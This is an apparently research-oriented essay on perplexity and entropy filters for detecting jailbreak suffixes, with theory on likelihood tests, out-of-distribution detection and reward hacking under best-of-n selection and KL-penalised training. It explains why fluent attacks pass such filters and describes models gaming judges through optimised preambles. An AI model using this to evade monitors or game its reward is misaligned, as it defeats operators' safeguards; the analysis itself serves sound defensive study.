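Easy detections of GCG's gibberish can't account for this result. GCG supplied 200 of the 1,012 attacks, and the paper plots results with and without them but doesn't tabulate scores by family. The overall AUROC is the average of the families' AUROCs, weighted by their size. Even if every GCG prompt scored above every ordinary prompt, the other four families together would need an AUROC of about 0.90 to produce the overall 0.918. For accumulated entropy, they would need 0.85. One family could still be much harder to detect than the rest.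 The curves for GCG rise abruptly where the suffix begins, while those for AdvPrompter and Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN rise gradually and vary more from prompt to prompt.

### The effect of prompt length

An accumulated score, unlike an average, can also be high just because a prompt is long. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report no control for length. If the attacks were longer on average, the detector could have given them higher scores for their length alone, even if it detected nothing unusual in the suffixes.

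With zero slack, even ordinary text eventually triggers an alarm. Suppose that Z is independent from token to token, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. W then behaves like a random walk that can't go below zero, and over T tokens its highest point averages about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi T}{2}} \approx 1.25\sqrt{T}$$

This is about 12.5 for 100 tokens and 50 for 1,600, and it passes the plotted threshold of 43.9 at roughly 1,200 tokens. Real entropies are not independent, and W would stay low for longer in text that tends to fall below the baseline. Even so, a threshold tuned on short questions might not work for long documents.

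The slack experiments leave the same doubt. The average F1 over the six models was 0.77 with a slack of 0.5, 0.81 with zero and 0.85 with −0.5. At 0.5, it was no better than that of the best windows. A slack of −0.5 adds half a unit for every token, or 50 units over 100 tokens, which makes the score depend more on length. If the attacks were longer, one would expect F1 to rise as the slack falls. The same pattern could also arise if fluent suffixes raise entropy only slightly, since a positive slack would cancel a small rise. Testing a rule that only counted tokens would help separate the two explanations.

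*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) also studied entropy, estimating next-token entropy from the internal layers of three models as they read a prompt. It has a similar limitation because it compared ordinary prompts with plainly worded harmful requests, not optimized attacks. One of its scores is the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful requests, down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. That score's average AUROC was 0.94 on both Llama and Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma.

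When Nikolenko and colleagues used harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, the averages fell to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.44. In one comparison on Llama the AUROC was 0.09, so the harmful requests nearly always scored lower than the harmless ones. If the score measured harmful intent, a harder comparison should push the AUROC toward 0.5, not far below it. The score must therefore reflect some other difference between the sets of prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to the structure of the prompts. They list prompt length as one influence on entropy and leave a comparison with a length-based detector to future work.

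### Attacks outside the benchmark

The thresholds in the main benchmark were tuned on examples of all five kinds of attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tested each kind with a threshold tuned only on the others. With zero slack, the change-point detector averaged an F1 of 0.47 and the windows 0.48. These scores are not comparable to the earlier 0.82, because each test had far fewer attacks than ordinary prompts. The comparison favored the windows, since they picked the best window length for each test after seeing the results. Still, the detector had no clear advantage on kinds of attack that its threshold had not been tuned on. With a slack of −0.5, it did slightly better than the windows, 0.51 against 0.48.

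The researchers suggest using the detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard. The detector needs only probabilities that the chatbot already computes while reading the prompt, whereas the first version of Llama Guard took 0.55 seconds per prompt. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to that version. The share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%, but false alarms also fell, so the F1 score rose from 0.81 to 0.82. The researchers chose the detector's threshold using results on the same stream, so the savings might be smaller on new traffic.

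All the attacks in that stream had optimized suffixes. The researchers acknowledge that a harmful request without a suffix has entropy similar to the system prompt's, so the detector would often let it through without a check by Llama Guard. An operator who used this arrangement to save computation could lose protection against the simplest harmful requests.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not search for suffixes that evade their own detector. Some of the GCG suffixes came from a search that was also designed to evade Llama Guard, but that search did not reward low entropy or low accumulated surprisal. The benchmark also has no PAIR or TAP attacks and no human-written jailbreaks. Such prompts often have no separate suffix, so entropy may not change at any particular point in the text.

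## What probability theory says about likelihood tests

Every detector described so far works on some kinds of attack and fails on others. A theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 explains much of this pattern. It identifies the best possible test for telling two known distributions apart, and we can use it to work out which attacks a perplexity filter suits best.

### The best test between two distributions

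Suppose that ordinary texts come from a distribution *p* and attacks from a distribution *q*. A test is then a set of texts to flag. Its false alarm rate is the total probability of that set under *p*, and its detection rate is the total probability under *q*. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test with the same false alarm rate, or a lower one, catches more attacks than the test that flags a text when

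$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} > c$$

where *c* is the constant that produces that rate. Statisticians call this the most powerful test.

In the proof, flagging a text *x* adds *p(x)* to the false alarm rate and *q(x)* to the detection rate. The ratio *q(x)/p(x)* is greater than *c* for every text that the test flags and at most *c* for every other text. Replacing flagged texts with unflagged ones that add the same total to the false alarm rate therefore can't raise the detection rate.

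Now suppose that an attack is a random string of N tokens, with all V tokens in the vocabulary equally likely at each position. Every such string has the same probability, V to the power −N. By the definition of perplexity, the base model gives the string a probability of PPL(x) to the power −N. The ratio is then

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \left(\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(x)}{V}\right)^{N}$$

Among texts of the same length, this ratio rises with perplexity, so flagging a high ratio is the same as flagging high perplexity. If the base model describes ordinary text correctly, a perplexity filter is the most powerful test against random strings.

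When texts differ in length, a single threshold is no longer quite the best. The formula gives a threshold of V times the Nth root of *c*. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the value of *c* that gives a threshold of 1,000 for 20-token strings gives about 23,000 for 100-token strings. The threshold can be higher for long texts because long random strings nearly always have very high perplexity.

The lemma also shows what happens when attacks are not random. Here is an invented language with only five possible texts:

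| Text | Ordinary use | Random attack | Attack written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

An operator who can tolerate a 15% false alarm rate could flag the two least probable texts, D and E. This catches 40% of random attacks, more than any other choice at that rate. But it catches only 15% of the attacks written by a model, which is no better than flagging texts at random. Flagging C works best against those attacks and catches 50% of them, even though C is more common in ordinary use than D or E.

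### Which attacks are close to random

A token search with no fluency requirement is close to the random case. It can use any token, and its objective doesn't reward readable text. It keeps the strings that make the model comply, but whether a string works probably has little to do with how likely it is as language. A detector that doesn't measure whether a string works therefore can't easily distinguish the results from random draws. The evidence from GCG fits this, because its suffixes seem to have had about the same surprisal under GPT-2 as random tokens.

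An attack that a language model writes is different. Its average surprisal under the base model has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\ln p(x)] = H(q) + D(q \,\|\, p)$$

H(q) is the entropy of the attack distribution, or how unpredictable the attacks are even to someone who knows how the attacker writes. D(q‖p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) over attacks, which measures how far the attacks depart from ordinary text. A perplexity filter measures only the sum. Suppose ordinary text averages 3 nats per token, and an attacker's model writes predictable prose with an entropy of 1.8 nats and a divergence of 1.2. The attacks also average 3 nats, so perplexity doesn't separate them from ordinary text. The likelihood ratio can separate them because its logarithm grows by an average of 1.2 nats per token. After 20 tokens, that adds up to 24 nats, or a factor of about 26 billion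 in favor of the attack.

To use that ratio, the operator needs *q*, a model of how attackers write. A classifier trained on attacks and ordinary prompts supplies one indirectly, because the odds it assigns, once adjusted for how common attacks were in its training data, estimate the ratio. The estimate can be wrong when new attacks differ from the training examples, as happened with Galinkin and Sablotny's detector on one collection of user prompts. If attacks have exactly the same distribution as ordinary text, the ratio is 1 for every text and no test on the text alone can beat chance.

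### How many strings pass

Even a strict filter leaves an attacker an enormous number of strings to choose from. One can estimate the number with the typical set, the set of texts whose average surprisal is close to what the model expects. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give the standard definition. If H is the model's entropy per token and ε is a small margin, a text of N tokens is typical when

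$$H - \varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \;\le\; H + \varepsilon$$

For long enough texts, almost everything the model generates falls in this set.

Each typical text has a probability of at least e to the power −N(H + ε), and probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most e to the power N(H + ε) typical texts. A similar argument gives a minimum of about e to the power N(H − ε). The number of typical texts is therefore roughly e to the power NH, which equals the perplexity to the power N.

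At a perplexity of 20, a 20-token text has about 20²⁰, or 10²⁶, typical strings. With a margin of 0.3 nats per token, the bounds on that number are about 10²³ and 10²⁹. The estimate is rough because the text is so short and real entropy varies with context. Still, a program that checked a billion strings per second would need more than three billion years to check 10²⁶.

| Perplexity | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
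|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |
| 20 | 10¹³ | 10²⁶ | 10⁵² |
| 100 | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁸⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰ | 10⁶⁰ | 10¹²⁰ |

The filter rules out nearly all strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, of which only one in 10⁶⁸, or about 10²⁶ strings, is typical at a perplexity of 20. Lowering the perplexity to 10 leaves about one in a million of these, but an attacker can restore the number to 10²⁶ by using 26 tokens instead of 20.

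These figures are counts of candidates, not successful attacks. If one typical string in 10¹⁵ made a model comply, about 10¹¹ strings of 20 tokens would succeed, but if only one in 10³⁰ did, probably none would. Probability theory doesn't determine what share succeeds. The evidence that some candidates work comes from the experiments in which fluent attacks passed filters and succeeded.

The count also helps explain why the strings from Boreiko and colleagues' adapted search had perplexities just under the filter's limit. The number of strings grows so steeply with perplexity that most of those the filter allows are near the limit. A search that doesn't favor more fluent strings below the limit will usually end there.

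### Models that prefer foreign images

Researchers working on images had already found that likelihood tests can miss unfamiliar data. They used density models, which learn from a collection of images to estimate the probability density of any new image. They meant to flag an image as foreign if its density was low, just as a perplexity filter flags improbable text.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a model called Glow. It measured bits per dimension, the image counterpart of average surprisal, which is lower for more probable images.

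| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |

In both cases the model gave a higher likelihood to images unlike any it had seen. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value amounts to about 3,300 bits per image. The effect was present throughout training and wasn't due to a few outliers. It also occurred with two other types of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts tokens.

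The effect went in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not give a higher likelihood to animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the difference by the location and variance of the data and the curvature of the model's density. In a simple case, a bell curve fitted to data with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 is used to score foreign data with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. The foreign data all lie near the peak, so their log density is about 0.5 nats higher on average than that of the original data. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference adds up to about 1,500 nats.

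*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the problem as particularly likely when the foreign data are "simpler" than the training data. This resembles the FiQA result, where planted documents had lower perplexity than the real passages because their prose was more predictable.

### Testing for typical scores

The most probable text can be very unusual. In the toy language of three color words, red has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. The most probable text of 100 words is "red" repeated 100 times, with a perplexity of 1.25, but it would occur only about once in five billion texts. Almost every text of that length has around 20 words other than red and a perplexity near 1.89.

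Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) suggest that the same thing happens with images. They mention an all-black image that had the highest density of any input tested on a FashionMNIST model, although nobody had observed the model generating one. They propose flagging scores that are too high as well as too low. Their test averages the negative log-likelihoods of a batch of one or more inputs and compares the result with the average on the training data. It flags the batch if the difference in either direction exceeds a threshold, which they set by repeatedly resampling ordinary data held out of training.

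The test detected foreign images in several cases where a one-sided threshold had failed. But for the same two image collections, its success varied drastically with the type of model.

The test also has a weakness that matters for fluent attacks. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the test will detect a foreign distribution unless that distribution's typical set lies inside the model's own. They add that a model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, so more foreign distributions can fit inside it. Language allows many continuations at most points, which makes it possible for many attacks to have typical scores.

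Testing passages in batches could help when the scores of real and planted passages overlap but differ on average. Real FiQA passages had an average perplexity of 20.1 with a standard deviation of 13.9, so a single passage at the planted average of 11.4 is unremarkable. The average of 25 real passages would have a standard error of only about 2.8, so a batch averaging 11.4 would be about three standard errors below the real average. But the operator would need a batch made up mostly of planted passages, which might happen if the whole batch came from one contributor.

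### Comparing two models

Another remedy, based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, is to estimate a likelihood ratio. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that features with little bearing on what an input is can dominate its likelihood. Their model trained on DNA from ten known classes of bacteria barely distinguished them from 60 classes discovered later, because its likelihoods depended heavily on the share of the bases G and C in a sequence. In the FashionMNIST model, likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of black pixels.

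They therefore trained a background model on copies of the training data in which they had randomly changed some of the letters or pixels. The changes destroy most of the meaningful structure but keep the general statistics. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \ln p_{\text{full}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels, and a low score means the input lacks the structure the full model learned.

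| Familiar data | Foreign data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria | Later-discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The image results went from almost entirely wrong to very good. The improvement on DNA was smaller, and the more closely foreign bacteria were related to known ones, the harder they were to detect.

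The method rests on strong assumptions. Ren and colleagues assume that an input has a background part and a meaningful part that arise independently, and that the full model is more sharply tuned to the meaningful part. They also chose the background model's settings using other foreign data, such as a different set of letter images. They report that simulated foreign data can be used instead, but either way the method includes a guess about what foreign inputs look like.

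For prompts, a ratio of this kind might reduce false alarms on Finnish or code, since two models trained mostly on English would both assign such text low probability. It would probably do little against fluent attacks, because a well-written jailbreak has as much meaningful structure as any other prompt and would get a normal score.

### When the density model is perfect

Many explanations attribute the image failures to inaccurate models. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue that the problem would remain even if the model matched the true distribution exactly.

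Their argument starts from the principle that if two descriptions of an object contain the same information, a detector with unlimited data should classify both the same way. Density tests violate this principle because density depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, suppose a square's side is equally likely to have any length between 0 and 1. All squares then have the same density when measured by side, but when measured by area, a square with a side of 0.1 has nine times the density of one with a side of 0.9. A density test would therefore treat the larger square as more anomalous only when squares are measured by area.

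Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give every point any chosen density, as long as the densities stay above some positive minimum. It can make the density uniform, so that neither a density threshold nor the typicality test can pick out anomalies. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution.

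Le Lan and Dinh argue that the usual coordinates are arbitrary too, even if nobody chose them to fool a detector, because an image's pixel values depend on the camera, its tuning and later processing. They construct an image with rare white pixels scattered among shades of black. A person would see the white pixels as the anomalies. But the black shades are spread over a much larger range of values, so their density is no higher than that of white, and a perfect density test flags only a particular dark gray.

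Another reply is that the distributions of animal photographs and house-number photographs don't overlap, so a perfect model of one would give the other zero density. A paper written at the same time assumes this and concludes that errors in the model cause the failures. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption, since even slight random noise in the images would make the two distributions overlap. The assumption can't hold for text scored by an actual base model, which gives every string some probability.

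The argument from coordinates doesn't apply directly to text, because a string has a probability rather than a density, and relabeling the strings leaves their probabilities unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this but say that a similar problem arises from the choice of what to count as the same input. Suppose people ask for directions to the station in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in a million, while a stock legal phrase has a single wording with a probability of one in 10,000. Each request is 100 times less probable than the phrase, but the requests are together ten times more probable than the phrase if they all count as the same input.

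Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios as a more promising approach, since ratios stay the same under a change of coordinates. To use a ratio, the user has to specify a second distribution, which is a guess about how anomalies arise. A plain density threshold is equivalent to a ratio whose second distribution is uniform, the same assumption that makes the perplexity filter optimal. Le Lan and Dinh also cite a proof that no test can beat chance against an unspecified outlier distribution. For any filter, the attacks might consist only of texts that it passes.

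### Repetition and low surprisal

Very low surprisal can be abnormal in text too. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that read scanned documents, describes a finding by Holtzman and colleagues that a repeated phrase becomes more probable with each occurrence. If a phrase averaged 4 nats per token the first time, 1 nat the second time and 0.1 nats after that, ten copies in a row would average 0.58 nats per token, a perplexity of about 1.8. No ordinary paragraph scores nearly that low, but a filter that flags only high perplexity would pass the repeated text.

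Language models tend to predict more repetition than people produce. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), 62% of a language model's next-token predictions had already appeared in the preceding 128 words, compared with 49% of tokens in human text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) reports that models produce unreasonably repetitive text, particularly when a program searches for the most probable output. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some point to words that many other words lead into, while others argue that each repetition makes the next more likely. *Repetition In Repetition Out* emphasizes the training data, because repetition there correlated strongly with repetition in the generated text across five data sets.

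A search can therefore produce abnormal text whether it rewards high likelihood or ignores likelihood. A lower limit on perplexity would catch extreme repetition, but it would also flag legitimate text such as lists, forms and standard legal clauses.

### Surprisal and meaning

A likelihood test also responds to changes in wording that have little to do with changes in meaning. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, study attacks that alter a few characters to change a classifier's verdict. Against one model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, their method succeeded every time, with an average of about 1.5 character changes. They argue that such changes easily preserve a sentence's meaning, but a misspelling can still be very improbable. Here are three endings for a sentence that begins "This film is",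 with invented probabilities:

| Ending | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| bad | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| goodd | 0.00001 | 11.51 |

Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the surprisal by only 0.51 nats, while the typo raises it by 8.52 nats without changing the meaning. A perplexity filter would therefore be far more likely to flag the typo. Any model trained to predict text will give high probability to many pairs of sentences with opposite meanings, because people write both.

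How much an operator can infer from a passing score depends on the kinds of attacks the filter faces. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the filter flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts. If half the attacks are gibberish and the filter catches exactly those, a prompt that passes has about a one in 2,000 chance of being an attack. If all the attacks are fluent and the filter catches none, the chance is still about one in 1,000. The score is the same in both cases. It supports the conclusion that the text resembles ordinary text to this base model, but no conclusion about what the text will cause another model to do.

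## When a model's own outputs are searched

Attackers search over a model's inputs to find attack prompts, and developers also search over its outputs. They may sample many answers and keep the one that scores highest, or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Either method can produce answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Likelihood can help detect reward hacking only if the resulting answers have unusual surprisal.

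### The best of n samples

The simplest search draws n answers independently from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Take any kind of answer that the base model gives with probability q. The search can select such an answer only if at least one of the n samples is of that kind, and all n samples miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Therefore

$$P(\text{selected answer is of this kind}) \;\le\; 1-(1-q)^n \;\le\; nq$$

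This holds for any scoring rule. The selected share reaches the middle expression if the score ranks every answer of this kind above all others.

Suppose a perplexity filter flags 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring answer from each batch of 1,000, the filter flags at most 9.5% of the selected answers. The rate approaches 9.5% only if the score strongly favors improbable text. If the score is unrelated to perplexity, the filter still flags 1 in 10,000, and if the score favors probable text, it flags fewer.

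If the base model shows some harmful behavior once in a million answers, the same selection can make it up to 1,000 times more common, or about one answer in 1,000. If the harmful answers are worded in ordinary language, the filter flags them no more often than other answers.

A better detector would be limited too. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the selected answers from the base model is at most

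$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 1,000 samples, this is 5.9 nats. The divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so even a detector with the exact scoring rule would get, on average, at most 5.9 nats of evidence from a selected answer. For a 500-token answer, that is 0.012 nats per token.

Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues show how inaccurate it can be, using a model with only two possible answers, each with probability one half. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is rare. If no answer has a probability above one in a trillion, the error at 1,000 samples is at most 0.000002 nats.

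### Several rounds of selection

A developer who draws 100 samples can choose once among 100 complete answers, or build one answer in ten steps, choosing among 10 continuations at each step. The single choice produces a divergence of at most 3.6 nats. Each smaller choice produces at most 1.4 nats, and because divergences from successive choices add up, the ten together produce at most 14 nats.

The limit on how much likelier selection can make a particular behavior rises even faster. Choosing once among 100 options can make the behavior at most 100 times likelier, while choosing among 10 options ten times in a row can multiply its probability by up to 10 each time, or 10 billion in total. A one-in-a-million behavior could then become nearly certain. All these figures are upper bounds, and a score that rewards something the model already does most of the time will change its answers much less.

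More selection also raises the score more reliably than it raises quality. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the best of n samples matches or beats a fresh sample on the score with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99.9% for 1,000 samples. But *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a worst-case bound showing that the selected sample's shortfall in true quality can grow with the square root of n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction once. Developers worry about the case where it rises to a peak and then falls. None of these results depends on surprisal, so quality can fall while surprisal stays normal.

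### Answers tuned to please a judge

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes optimization through a model's weights, through selection among its outputs, and through its prompts. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Alazraki, Tan and colleagues optimized through prompts, then tested whether a perplexity filter could detect the effect on the answers.

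Alazraki and colleagues trained one model to write preambles, which are instructions placed before a user's question. A second model, which they left unchanged, answered the question. A third model, the judge, graded the answer from 1 to 10, and this grade was the first model's reward. The researchers compared the results with simpler ways of influencing the judge, all of which altered a finished answer.

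They used a windowed filter with ten-token windows and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of untouched answers. They also asked 16 annotators, who knew what kinds of manipulation to expect, to mark manipulated answers. These are the results for Command R7B, a small model from the company Cohere:

| Treatment of the answer | Judge's score | Flagged by filter | Marked by readers |
|---|---|---|---|
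| None | 7.29 | at most 5% | 12% |
| Optimized preamble | 7.93 | 10% | 14% |
| Lengthened | 7.31 | 9% | 49% |
| Added claim that most people approve | 7.32 | 7% | 100% |
| Added invented citation | 7.40 | 12% | 96% |
| Polished version added | 7.61 | 34% | 95% |
| Added phrase found by word search | 7.41 | 96% | 97% |

The optimized preambles raised the score most, but the filter caught only 10% of the resulting answers, about twice its false alarm rate. It caught 96% of the answers containing a phrase found by word-by-word search, much as it catches suffixes found by token search in prompts. The filter nearly always missed the claims of popularity because they were ordinary sentences, though readers spotted them easily.

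The reader test was too small to rule out a modest increase in suspicion. The researchers apparently divided 400 answers among the seven treatments, or about 57 each, so the difference between 14% and 12% is about one answer.

The higher scores did not reflect better answers. Across the three models tested, accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions was 44.2% with the preambles and 45.9% without them. Human experts rated 240 of Command R7B's answers at 6.24 with preambles and 6.22 without, while the judge's scores differed by 0.64. The researchers suggest that layout raised the judge's scores, since the preambles led the model to organize its reasoning under clear headings.

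Some of the preambles were strange even though the answers were not. Those written for a Llama model were often repetitive and poorly written. In a variant where the preamble writer received no instruction, it sometimes produced apparently meaningless strings of characters. The training put little weight on keeping the preambles fluent, but a normal language model still wrote every answer. A filter on the preambles might have found signs of the search that a filter on the answers missed.

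This was a fixed test, so the preambles got past the filter without any pressure to do so.

### Surprisal after optimization

Few researchers have measured the surprisal of outputs known to be reward-hacked. The measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. They show how optimization affects surprisal, but they may not show how reward hacking affects it, because a high reward on such problems usually means a correct answer.

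Surprisal tends to fall in these studies. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the perplexities of trained models' answers under the base model matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that models increasingly gave answers with low perplexity under the base model as training progressed. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) found that one common training method produced answers whose likelihoods were concentrated in a narrow range.

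A filter for high perplexity would therefore tend to flag these trained models less often than the base model. Low perplexity would not be a useful warning either, because it also accompanies real improvement. The method in *Reasoning with Sampling* gets better answers from a base model without any training, by favoring sequences to which the model already assigns high probability. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, conclude that the method's value comes from this preference for likely sequences.

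A search over tokens, by contrast, can produce very unlikely text. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a faster relative of GCG to find strings that would score highly under a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings. The highest-scoring string had a surprisal of about 1,340 nats under a Llama 2 chat model. If that covers all 133 tokens of the search's context, the average is about 10 nats per token, nearly as high as for random tokens.

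As with attack prompts, surprisal depends on where the search gets its candidates. Reinforcement learning samples them from a language model, so an answer that exploits the reward can be as fluent as a good one. Two papers describe ways to look for such answers without relying on surprisal. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studies models that exploit a loophole while writing out a plausible but false chain of reasoning, and looks for this by measuring how much reasoning the model needs to obtain its reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) looks for answers that are outliers in a reward model's internal representation.

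### Closeness with a correlated score

Developers also use likelihood to limit drift during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\text{average score} \;-\; \beta \, D(\text{trained model} \,\|\, \text{base model})$$

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the model's behavior close to the base model's by keeping its probabilities close.

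Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show when a penalty of this general kind gives a guarantee. They assume that the score has a positive correlation r with true quality on the base model's own behavior. They then measure the change with a different quantity, the chi-squared divergence. This is the average, over the new model's behavior, of how many times likelier each action has become, minus 1. With gains in standard deviations under the base model, their theorem is

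$$\text{gain in quality} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in score} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The theorem also applies to the best of n samples. If every answer is rare, the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Suppose that r is 0.8 and scores follow a normal distribution:

| Samples | KL bound (nats) | Chi-squared | Gain in score | Guaranteed gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
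| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 4.26 | 1.54 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49.3 | 2.51 | none |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 3.24 | none |

Closeness does protect here when n is small. In this example, the correlation alone guarantees that quality improves only up to about 22 samples, though quality may still improve beyond that.

The guarantee applies to everything a system does and the situations it reaches. A limit on how much each individual choice changes is weaker, because small changes can build up over a long task. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulation of diabetes care in which a system gives slightly less insulin than the base system at each step, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that limits on individual choices generally can't guarantee any minimum quality over long tasks.

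The experiments support this. On the diabetes task, the base system scored −72.6 on true quality (in thousands), and training with no penalty lowered the score to −599. A KL penalty on individual actions gave −73.4, no better than the base system, while a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together gave −47.6. Both penalties were set to their best strength, which would be hard to find without measuring true quality.

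For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two approaches coincide because the whole answer counts as one choice. The difference between them matters more for agents that use tools or act over many turns. In the chatbot test, the score fell from the base model's 16.37 to 9.16 with no penalty, but was 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty.

### Rare but very large errors

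Kwa and colleagues consider a score that is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Suppose it is 1,000 points too high for one answer in a billion. Raising the frequency of such answers to one in 1,000 adds about 1 point to the average score and produces 0.013 nats of divergence. If errors of a million points occur once in 10¹⁸ answers, raising their frequency to one in a million also adds 1 point, but produces only 0.00003 nats of divergence.

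Errors in a score are heavy-tailed when the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero, and still be no better than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

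If the reward errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, keeping the model close to the original does protect quality. Gradually relaxing the penalty on divergence then raises true quality, without limit in the idealized model. The reward models tested appeared to be light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. Even the high-scoring string found by the token search would raise the average score by only about 0.02 if used for 1% of answers, while adding about 13 nats of divergence. With the same divergence, one could instead choose the best of more than a million ordinary answers.

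Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would usually find the catastrophic solutions, and they point out that a bounded score rules them out. But a bounded score can still be hacked, as happened with Alazraki and colleagues' judge, which graded from 1 to 10. It is also doubtful that a score's error is independent of the answer's quality in practice. Earlier work had found that strong optimization lowered quality even with ordinary reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be worse.

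They argue that their result exposes a weakness of KL divergence itself, which remains even when the divergence is measured over all the situations a system reaches. The chi-squared penalty is stricter because, if the score's variance under the base model is finite, a chi-squared divergence near zero allows only a small change in the average score.

Limiting how much likelier any single answer can become also protects against rare behavior much better than limiting the average change across answers. A KL limit of 10 nats, which constrains only the average, would allow a one-in-a-trillion behavior to appear in about 39% of answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 samples has about the same KL bound, but it can make that behavior at most 60,000 times likelier, or about 6 in 100 million.

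### Behavior the base model can't rule out

Even a strict limit does little if the base model gives too much probability to bad behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this is likely in new situations. A base model imitates people, but it can't reliably predict what they would do in circumstances unlike its training data. It must therefore give some probability to actions that no person would take, and reinforcement learning can find those actions.

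Their theorem concerns an idealized predictor that gives weight to every computable hypothesis, with more for simpler ones. For any hypothesis about how people act, there is another in which they act the same way until some new event, then do whatever gets the most reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second hypothesis is only slightly more complex, and data from before the event fit both equally well. If such hypotheses have one millionth of the total weight, a system can switch to pursuing reward after the event with a total penalty of at most 13.8 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

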